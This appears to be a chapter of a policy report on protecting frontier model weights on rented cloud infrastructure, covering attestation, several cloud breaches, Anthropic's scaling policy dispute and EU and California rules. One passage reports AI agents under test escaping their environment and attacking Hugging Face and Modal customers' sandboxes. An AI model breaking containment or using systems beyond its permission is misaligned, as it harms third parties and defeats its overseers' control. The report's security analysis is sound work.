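The host still has physical access to the machines, and research published in 2025 showed that such access can defeat some of the protections that confidential computing provides. Intel and AMD replied that these attacks fall outside their products' threat models, which list the attacks the products are designed to stop. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper takes a similar position for Nvidia, covering "basic physical attacks" but excluding "sophisticated physical attacks", which it does not define.

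This limit is reasonable for a chip maker but awkward for licensing, because the host that confidential computing should guard against also employs the staff who can open the servers. Attestation itself depends on guards and vetted technicians, since a signed report is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it.

Proposals for the highest security level, SL5, also rely on the design of the physical facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities meant to reach SL5, with strictly separated systems, one-way data links and tight limits on physical access. RAND proposes them for serving finished models, not for training. It says builders could use existing technology, and accepts fixed software and limited connectivity as trade-offs.

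The developer still depends on the chip maker for firmware and signing keys. A valid signature shows that Nvidia released the firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws. The developer must keep its list of approved versions up to date, and the host must install the updates. Anyone who obtained a chip's private key could produce convincing false reports. Outsiders have trouble judging how well this works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by Gu, Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues, calls Nvidia's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it fits together before they could test it, and they reported their security findings to Nvidia.

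Confidential mode reduces the danger from the host's management network. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPUs close every management path that could reach a customer's data and leave only basic information about the card's health available.

The supply chain is harder to check remotely. Attestation can show that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not whether someone added a device to the board around it between the factory and the data centre, so somebody has to inspect deliveries.

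Finally, the host can switch the machines off. Nvidia excludes denial of service from its threat model, and encryption cannot prevent a host from cutting the power. A shutdown threatens the developer's schedule more than the secrecy of the weights, because the hardware destroys its temporary keys when a virtual machine shuts down or a GPU resets.

### What a reviewer could accept

If a run used confidential mode throughout, a reviewer could accept attestation reports as direct evidence about several controls that the host would otherwise have to vouch for. The reports can show that the hypervisor and the host's administrators had no ordinary way to read the memory, that the GPUs ran approved firmware, and that debugging modes were off. If the attested software also encrypts every checkpoint, the host stores only encrypted copies, which makes a stolen drive much less dangerous.

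The reviewer should collect the reports directly from the machines, including its own random number in each request. If the developer passed on a summary instead, the reviewer would again have to trust the applicant. The reviewer would also need a list, made during an inspection, of the chips installed at the approved site. A genuine report proves that a genuine machine exists somewhere, but without the list the reviewer could not tell whether that machine was one of those doing the training.

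Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, whereas Corvex advertises proof that the system remains uncompromised while it runs. Because technicians replace failed servers during a run, a licence could require a new attestation report whenever a server joins and at set intervals for the other servers.

Nearly complete coverage would not be enough. If 1,990 of the 2,000 servers produced valid reports, the other ten would together have enough GPU memory to hold seven copies of the 2-terabyte model. The reviewer would want the key server to refuse those ten, and would want a record of every refusal.

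Attestation might eventually help with more than security. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could let a developer prove detailed facts about a training run, such as which data it used, without revealing the data or code, though in 2024 they thought this needed further research.

Attestation provides no evidence about the remaining host controls in the responsibility matrix. It can't show that guards checked a visitor, that the host vetted a technician, or that network equipment outside the protected machines enforced the limit on outgoing traffic. Nvidia tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". The reviewer would have to inspect the remaining controls or rely on somebody who had.

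## Breaches that crossed between host and customer, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, intruders have broken into rented systems through a badly configured firewall rule, an old signing key and a supplier with weak security. Attestation would not have revealed any of these weaknesses. The customer was responsible for some of them and the host for others.

Across the four incidents below, intruders took bank records, government email and ordinary business data. They reached models only at Fireworks AI, which describes those models as incomplete. None of the incidents was a theft of a complete set of frontier model weights, but the routes the intruders used also exist around a training run on rented machines.

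### Capital One on AWS, 2019

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a software engineer who had once worked for AWS, copied the records of about 106 million people from storage that the American bank Capital One rented from AWS. The bank had misconfigured the firewall in front of one of its web applications, so it passed outsiders' requests on to places they should not reach. One was the AWS metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs on a customer's virtual machines. Thompson made the firewall request credentials and pass them to her. The credentials allowed her to list and read the bank's stored files, which is far more access than a firewall needs. Capital One had encrypted the data but said afterwards that her access also allowed her to decrypt it.

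The controls that failed were the bank's responsibility. AWS said its infrastructure had worked as designed, which is correct under its published division of duties. But the design made the theft easier, because the metadata service answered any request from the machine without checking where the request had originated. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon over this weakness in October 2019. The following month, AWS released a version that is harder to exploit, though customers had to choose to require it.

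Neither company noticed the theft. On 17 July, 117 days after it began, a stranger emailed Capital One a link to a GitHub page that pointed to the stolen data. The bank confirmed the breach two days later and announced it on 29 July, the day the FBI arrested Thompson.

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. It found that the bank had moved major operations to the cloud from about 2015 without first assessing the risks effectively, and had not corrected the problems in good time. The OCC criticised the bank's network security, its controls against data loss and its handling of alerts. It also found that internal auditors had missed many weaknesses, and that the board had not held managers to account over some of the concerns the auditors raised. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action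 that also named Amazon as a defendant.

The OCC penalised only the customer, Capital One, as a regulator would under a sole-applicant licence. That seems fair here because Capital One could have fixed the firewall and the excessive permissions itself. A developer could make the same mistake by giving a monitoring program credentials that open every stored checkpoint.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023

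The theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud in 2023 was a failure by the host. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that examined major incidents, reported on it in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board attributed the intrusion to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It found that the hackers broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

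When someone logs in to a cloud service, the host's identity system issues a token, a small file that other services accept as proof of the login. The system signs each token with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it could forge tokens. Tokens signed with a consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes, but Microsoft's email service did not check which kind of key had been used. Microsoft explained in September 2023 that its email developers had assumed a shared software library made this check. This was the same kind of misunderstanding as in the earlier traffic limit example, except that both sides worked for the host.

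The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft should have retired the key in March 2021. It had been replacing its consumer keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a large outage. It also had no automatic warning about old keys. The Board found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

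Microsoft could not tell the Board how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 the company had suggested, without evidence, that the key leaked through a crash report, and it did not correct its public account until March 2024.

Customers could not have prevented the forged logins, because strong passwords and second factors protect the step before the system issues a token, and the hackers skipped that step. A developer whose staff log in through the host's identity system would be exposed in the same way. Only checkpoints encrypted with keys held elsewhere would stay safe.

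A customer also discovered the intrusion. The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June 2023, about a month after the intrusion began, and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft told the public on 11 July.

Microsoft paid less in public penalties than Capital One had. The Board could make recommendations but could not fine anyone. Microsoft promised to reform its security and gave customers some logs it had previously charged extra for. The victims had their email stolen, and under a licence that penalised only the applicant, they would also have faced a fine for a failure they could not correct. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so a similar breach today might not get a similar public investigation.

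### Modal Labs, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. They also breached Modal Labs, a New York cloud company that rents out computing power for AI. Reuters first reported the Modal breach, and Fortune (2026) then confirmed it.

Modal sells sandboxes, isolated environments where customers can run code without endangering other systems. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that one customer had published an endpoint that accepted commands over the internet without requiring a login. Anyone who found it could run code in that customer's sandboxes, and OpenAI's agents did so. Bubna also said that neither Modal's platform nor its isolation was compromised. Willison (2026) reproduces his statement.

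On this account, OpenAI failed to contain its agents and Modal's customer left out a login check, but none of Modal's own controls failed. Modal has an interest in this version, and no independent public finding confirms it. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check the effects on third parties.

Isolation between customers sometimes fails. In 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz described breaking into three AI platforms, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded malicious models, escaped from the containers that separated one customer from another, and moved through the rest of the service. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that one of the researchers said they had reached millions of confidential items, including models. The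 companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them. If Modal's isolation had been that weak, one customer's missing login could have exposed other customers.

Public accounts do not establish who first noticed the intrusion at Modal, when Modal told the customer, or who bore the cost. Fortune notes that the accounts published by OpenAI and Hugging Face did not name Modal. Hugging Face's own case is much clearer. It detected the intruders itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the same week, while it was still checking whether they had reached any partner or customer data.

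The Modal case raises the question of what a licence should require a host to do about a customer's mistakes. A host could scan for open endpoints and warn the customer, as some security companies already do for the whole internet, but the usual division of duties doesn't require it to. On a single-tenant cluster, the developer's contractors could leave a similar opening, and the host's isolation would not help because the opening and everything of value would be on the same side of it.

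### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI is both a host and a customer. It runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 companies, and it keeps some of its own machines with an outside cloud provider not named in public reports. In October 2026 it suffered two intrusions, one of them through that provider.

The timeline below combines Fireworks' bulletins with the dates that Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, published in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describe the bulletins.

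| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone has used its internal credentials to reach secrets, such as access keys, in customers' evaluation jobs |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin |
| 23 October | An intruder breaks into the outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines |
| 24 October | The intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines and runs an unauthorised program, which exposes more customer data; Fireworks detects this the same day |
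| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that customer data may be involved |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which Notion data was affected |
| 9 November | Notion tells its customers; Fireworks publishes a longer list of exposed data |

The second intrusion began with a failure at the outside provider. Fireworks' own separation then failed too, since someone who controlled its research machines could reach customer data from them. Nobody has publicly explained how the intruder entered the provider's systems or which protections were missing, so it is too early to divide the blame more precisely.

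#### Which intrusion exposed the incomplete models

Reports differ on what data each Fireworks AI intrusion affected. Bloomberg's article, republished as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), links the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" to the early-October intrusion. The summary line of Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) and the Russian business outlet Инк both mention model weights in connection with the second break-in. 杨 gives a single list for both intrusions.

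Fireworks' wording supports Bloomberg's reading but doesn't prove it. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the updated bulletin, which says that only stored secrets "were known to have been accessed" when Fireworks published the original. The update adds that Fireworks has "since then" found effects on billing information and, for a few accounts, on datasets and incomplete models. This reads as a correction to the notice about the first intrusion, which Fireworks published two weeks before the second intrusion. But "since then" could also cover everything Fireworks learned up to 9 November, including from the second intrusion, and Fireworks has not listed separately what that one exposed. The early-October intrusion is therefore the more likely source of these effects, but the question is unsettled.

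"Incomplete models" is also unclear. It could mean models that had not finished training, which is how 杨 renders it, or partial copies of finished ones. Fireworks advertises fine-tuning for open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the exposed files may have been customers' fine-tuned versions. None of these reports says that a frontier developer lost weights.

Fireworks' first bulletin was wrong about the models. TechRadar reports that it said the company had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. A reviewer who relied on the notice of 9 October would have believed for a month that no model had been affected. A licence that requires quick notice of a breach should therefore also require corrections, and a statement of "no evidence of access" should count as provisional until the host says which logs it examined.

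#### How the damage reached the customers' own systems

Fireworks' customers had also given it access to their own systems. The coding-software company Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. An intruder obtained the key through Fireworks and copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Some records contained further passwords and keys, which opened some of Cursor's internal tools.

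On 29 October the intruder used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. According to Cursor's account, reported in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), the copy stayed there for about 11 hours and tried to install a back door on the computers of up to 5,000 developers. Neither article says that anyone broke into Anthropic's systems.

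A frontier developer might similarly give its host a key for fetching training data or delivering logs. If the host's security failed, an attacker could use that key to enter systems that the host does not run and that the licence application might not mention.

Several companies have had to respond to the breach. Fireworks hired the security firm Palo Alto Networks to investigate and temporarily withdrew some of its services. Cursor took its marketplace offline, replaced credentials and stopped sending its model traffic through Fireworks. Notion disabled the feature that had used the affected data. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers, according to Инк, and offering them free credit monitoring, according to TechRadar. Reports up to late November mention no fine for Fireworks or its provider.

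The intruders in early October were probably looking for access keys rather than models. Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals access to AI services and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking that leaves the victim with the bill. If an SL3-type attacker reached incomplete models while looking for keys, a group that wanted weights could presumably have done more.

### Customers depend on the host's logs

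The State Department found the 2023 intrusion because it had paid for better logs. Its staff had written an alert based on MailItemsAccessed, a log that records each time someone opens an email. Microsoft then included this log only in its more expensive licences, so a customer with a cheaper licence would have been much less likely to notice the same attack. The Board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs by default at no extra charge, and Microsoft began extending them to more customers after the breach.

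When Microsoft put forward the crash-report explanation, it said it had no logs showing the theft of the key because it had not kept them long enough. At the time, it kept customers' audit logs for 90 days as standard, a period it later doubled. At Capital One, 117 days passed between the first theft and the stranger's email, so a 90-day log would have lost the earliest entries. A licence could require the host to keep records for the whole training run and for a year or more afterwards, since a thief may not use stolen weights immediately.

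Some AI hosts also charge extra for logs. According to a summary of a hosting platform comparison on the news aggregator daily.dev, Fireworks reserves audit logs for enterprise customers. This is weak evidence because the summary doesn't describe what the logs contain, but a frontier developer could easily check its contract and would probably be an enterprise customer anyway.

Notion disconnected from Fireworks the morning after the first warning and deleted its data there a day later. Because it had no view of Fireworks' systems, it then had to wait for Fireworks to work out what the intruder had accessed. A TechCrunch report, relayed in UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, implies that the second intrusion exposed the data. If so, Fireworks first warned Notion nine days after detecting the intruder, and Notion learned which data was affected six days after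 that.

Criminals use stolen credentials faster than that. Wiz traced two companies' keys after thefts from AI platforms in the autumn of 2026. Somebody tested each key within 30 minutes, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One key later received about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Together the two companies' bills would have exceeded $100,000 at list prices. If a key to a checkpoint store were stolen, a rule that gives the host three days to report would allow far too much time. The host would have to send its raw alerts to the developer as they appear, before it knows what they mean.

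The host may not know either. Infobae reports that after Wiz alerted the hosting company Northflank on 30 October, Northflank told customers to replace all the credentials they had stored with it. Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms with security incidents between October and early November. It found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all of them. One platform, Zeabur, decided to shut down after its breach. A small host's closure mainly inconveniences its customers, but if a developer's only training host closed during a run, the developer would have to move the checkpoints quickly and the reviewer would have to approve a new site.

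### What a reviewer could have seen beforehand

The table lists what each company could probably have shown a reviewer before its breach, and a check that might have revealed the weakness. The checks were chosen with hindsight, and a reviewer at the time would have had to pick them from among hundreds.

| Incident | Probably visible on paper | Weakness | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | AWS's audit reports; the bank's internal audits | A firewall with credentials that could read the bank's files | List what each machine's credentials can open |
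| Microsoft | Rules for creating and retiring keys | A 2016 key that still worked in 2023 | Ask for the age of every signing key in use |
| Modal | The design of the host's isolation | A customer's endpoint with no login | Scan the customer's addresses from outside |
| Fireworks AI | Security certificates; a policy on suppliers | A route to customer data from research machines at another company | Trace each copy of the data and every machine that can reach it |

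AWS's audit reports would not have helped with Capital One, because they covered AWS's controls. The bank's internal audits were more useful, since they had raised concerns that the board failed to act on. A reviewer who asked for open audit findings, and for the date by which managers had promised to fix each one, would at least have known which areas to examine.

At Microsoft, only the host could have answered the question about keys, and its answer might not have been enough, because staff could have described a sound policy without knowing that an old key still worked. The reviewer would have needed a list of keys generated by the identity system itself. It would have been even better to test whether a business mailbox accepted a token signed with a consumer key. Microsoft would have had to run or permit that test, since no outsider should hold such a key.

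The opening at Modal was the easiest to find because anyone on the internet could have used it. But an inspection before the customer published the endpoint would have found nothing, so the scan would have to run continuously.

Fireworks AI's website lists three international certifications, for information security (ISO 27001), privacy (ISO 27701) and the management of AI systems (ISO 42001). Its documentation says that its suppliers undergo "rigorous due diligence" and accept security obligations by contract, and that the company restricts and logs staff access to production systems, the ones customers use. Fireworks AI may have done all of this, but the intruder came in through development machines, which the statement about production systems does not cover.

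A developer training at a company like Fireworks would have a contract with Fireworks but none with the cloud provider Fireworks uses. The developer could not demand the provider's logs or send anyone to inspect the building, and it might not know the provider's name. The reviewer would have the same difficulty unless the licence required the host to disclose its own hosts and gave the reviewer access to them.

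## What developers must answer for on other companies' machines: Anthropic and the EU code

Anthropic has publicly promised to protect its models' weights from certain kinds of thieves, and it keeps those weights on machines that Amazon, Google and other companies operate. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy it has revised many times since September 2023, is therefore a good test of how far a developer will take responsibility for its hosts' security.

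Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger protection, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

This version worked rather like a licence that the company issued to itself. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether security was good enough. Anthropic promised to delete the weights if security fell short and temporary measures could not fill the gap. It also promised to pause training of any equally capable model until the standard was in place.

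### The attackers that ASL-3 covered

Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. That aim excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

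A footnote narrowed the promise about employees to cover only "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Until 14 May 2025, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic reasoned in the policy's changelog that the weapons risk comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. In its view, the few employees capable of stealing the weights would not change that risk much.

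A separate criterion for hosts, called "third-party environments", required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the rest of the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. That left the whole duty with Anthropic, as a sole-applicant licence would. But Anthropic was to put this documentation in an internal report, and it promised to publish only key materials with sensitive details removed. The criterion also referred to models "deployed" with a partner, so it may not have covered a model still in training on the partner's machines.

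Anthropic's published security plans mostly cover its own share of the work. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists 17 planned ASL-3 controls from October 2024, which it describes as non-binding. They include fake weights to trap intruders, sweeps for hidden listening devices, and approval by several people before anyone gets access to the real weights. The item on cloud security concerns Anthropic's own configuration mistakes, and the one on buying hardware concerns employees' computers. No item covers vetting a host's technicians, and the one on sweeps does not specify whose premises Anthropic would search.

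### The dispute over Amazon, Google and Microsoft

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also offer Claude from its data centres. The same day Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published a criticism there. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

1. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at its hosts.
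2. Customers can use Claude in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a host who ordered a theft could give a team almost unlimited physical access, for example by altering entry logs or redirecting a new server to another machine.
4. A competent team with that access could read the weights from a machine's memory.

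Habryka had no evidence that anyone had tried this. He inferred from product listings where the weights were. For the last step he relied partly on a paper in which Anthropic set out the measures needed to protect models from someone with physical access to the hardware. He believed that most of those measures were not yet standard in data centres. He complained that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised to do, though he did not think it had been especially reckless.

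Anthropic's staff gave two different answers. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that a host's executives could not extract the weights. According to Habryka, Clinton replied by email that the May 2025 change on insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote in the thread that this change put the threat outside the policy's scope, and that he doubted such teams existed at these companies.

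The first answer implies that the protection exists, and the second implies that Anthropic never promised it. Both can be true, but the second depends on whether people at another company count as Anthropic's insiders. The table lists three readings from the thread.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Host's technician with no permission to see weights | Host's executive who orders a theft |
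|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | Outsider, so covered | Part of an espionage team, so covered |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights (the footnote, read literally) | Insider, so excluded | Probably an insider, so excluded |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's later explanation) | Covered | Depends on what Anthropic has authorised |

The wording favours Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the changelog's justification for the exclusion is that few *employees* could steal a model. Karnofsky also had some support, since the definition he cited from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counts vendors and contractors with authorised access as insiders. He conceded that his reading might be the unusual one, and that after asking colleagues he still didn't know why the footnote referred to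 systems rather than the weights.

The readings differ greatly in how many people they exclude. Habryka guessed the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside. Neither published a count, and a reviewer would want one from the applicant, broken down by employer.

The commenters did not settle whether a host's team could extract the weights. Another commenter pointed to AWS's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no ordinary way to read a customer's memory. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of successful attacks. The physical attacks on confidential computing that researchers published in 2025 support his general point, but they do not show that anyone could carry one out unnoticed in an AWS building.

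### What version 3 removed

Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy, removing the list of attackers, the footnote on insiders and the third-party criterion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

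The separation matters a good deal for weight security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps the same structure:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
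| Replace the scarce experts needed to create new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Roughly SL4 on RAND's scale |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, searched by AI | Roughly SL4; protection even against insiders with the most access |

For the most capable models, the recommendation on insiders extends to the company's chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column on its own. But if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all of its competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them.

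Outsiders now depend on what Anthropic chooses to report. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers the security measures in place for its models. The February 2026 report has an appendix on weight security that lists notable controls, and a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions a similar appendix in the August edition. But Anthropic may redact details that its contracts with other companies require it to keep confidential, and it expects to redact some details about organisations it works with. A host's controls could easily fall into either category. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets its security goals, also has redactions, partly to avoid helping attackers.

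Anthropic must show an outside reviewer a fuller version of its public report when its models have crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, can request an outside review in other cases, though the result may stay private. Anthropic also commissions a check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check does not assess whether the security works. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, and this review would be the natural place to catch a weak hosting agreement.

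In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the whole approach, complaining that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. His complaint is fair when applied to hosted weights. In 2025 Habryka could compare a list of attackers with the facts as he understood them and conclude that Anthropic had probably broken its promise. The 2026 text gives critics much less to compare with the facts, although Anthropic's actual protections may well have improved since.

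### Hosts that also build rival models

Google trains Gemini, Amazon trains Nova, Microsoft has its own line of models, and SpaceX, which also rents machines to Anthropic, trains Grok. Each of these companies could benefit from examining Claude.

Habryka thought theft unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and about a 50% chance that at least one of them had a capable team. He defended these estimates on Twitter with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stolen weights raise its chance of having the best model by ten percentage points. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the theft pays unless discovery would wipe out more than 30% of that value.

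The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that executives do not make this calculation, because the theft would be a felony that could put them in prison and permanently damage the company. Habryka cited Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. Neither man dwelt on the hosts' financial stake in Anthropic, which also gives them a reason to keep Claude safe. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest as part of the November 2025 deal, so a thief at one of them would damage a company that their employer partly owns.

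Milder conflicts are more likely than theft. A host can see how many machines a rival's run uses, how long it lasts and how often it fails without accessing the weights. It might be slow to spend money on controls that only a competitor needs. It could also learn about the rival's security weaknesses and training schedule from a joint licence application. A reviewer could reduce that problem by taking evidence from each company separately and requiring the host to keep its own model developers away from the staff who run the rival's cluster.

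Anthropic also recommends that security for the most capable models defend against the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. Under such a rule, a host that also builds frontier models would no longer count as a threat once it held a licence itself. That seems too lenient for hosting, because a licence to train would show that the host develops its own models responsibly, but a bribed technician in one of its data centres could still steal a customer's weights.

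### Amazon as its own host

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, which covers models it develops itself. If one of these models reached a critical level of capability in weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, Amazon would apply measures to prevent unauthorised access to the model's weights. The framework describes existing protections in terms of AWS products. Amazon trains its models on Nitro-based servers in isolated networks and uses AWS's key service to protect the encryption keys for checkpoints.

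Amazon can make these statements directly because it employs the guards, designs the control chips and trains the model. A reviewer could ask Amazon alone about any row of the responsibility matrix. Anthropic may use the same kind of server, but it can only pass on what AWS tells it about most host controls.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside Amazon has a commercial reason to check. A customer such as Anthropic can demand audit reports and threaten to leave, whereas Amazon's model developers would have to challenge colleagues in another division. The framework also does not cover customers' models, so it gives no assurance about Claude.

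### The EU code and California's SB 53

Two laws have turned parts of these voluntary policies into obligations. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, in practice the developer of a very capable model, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". That wording covers rented data centres as well as owned ones. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's July 2025 code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, and Meta refused.

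California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that these include risks from models a company uses only internally.

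| | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | Developer | Developer |
| Security goal | Developer names the attackers, including non-state outsiders and insiders | Developer describes how it secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties" |
| Duties for the host | None | None |
| Evidence | Framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office | Published framework, with redactions allowed |
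| Report after a theft of weights | Within 5 days of learning of it | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Neither law sets a minimum level of security. A March 2025 draft of the EU code would have required at least SL3 on RAND's scale or an equivalent, but the final text lets each developer define its own security goal based on its models' capabilities. A developer could presumably write a goal that leaves the same uncertainty about insiders that caused the dispute over Claude.

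The code's list of measures is more demanding, and several of them apply inside the host's buildings. Developers must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies, and use confidential computing where appropriate. They must also restrict entry to data centres and have the sites inspected for unauthorised people and devices. Background checks extend to contractors who might reasonably obtain access to the weights. A developer may use other measures instead if they achieve the same objective.

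A developer that rents its machines can meet some of these requirements only through its hosts. Anthropic cannot inspect a site in Nueces County unless Lambda, or whoever runs the building, lets it in. A technician who replaces failed boards may or may not count as a contractor with potential access, but a cautious developer would treat the technician as one. The code does not specify what a hosting contract must contain.

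The evidence also comes late for anyone who wants to approve a training run in advance. The code requires the detailed report on a model before its release in the EU, which may be months after the first valuable checkpoint exists. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them. It can also evaluate a model itself, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models give it no express right to enter a host's data centre.

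In California, a developer's fine depends largely on what it has promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can owe up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

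SB 53 may encourage that vagueness, because a promise of protection against "corporate espionage teams, including those at our hosts" gives the attorney general something more definite to enforce than a promise of "appropriate security controls." Anthropic has put its SB 53 commitments in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of the RSP does not automatically break the law. The $1 million fine is small in any case, equal to about half an hour of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026.

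### How close this comes to a sole applicant

Like the sole-applicant design, both laws hold only the developer accountable. But neither requires the developer to bind its host by contract or to get anyone's approval before training starts.

Hosts do have some general duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and give national authorities an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. But those authorities do not assess whether a site is fit to hold frontier model weights, and they would have little influence over a cluster in Texas.

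Lawmakers and developers have considered giving hosts a direct role. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers about to train the most powerful models, but would not have made the operators answerable to the state for the security of the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* went further on security, suggesting that governments require secure development practices from both AI companies and cloud providers as a condition of government contracts. Because so many developers rent from American clouds, Anthropic expected this to work much like a market-wide rule and to take effect sooner than regulation.

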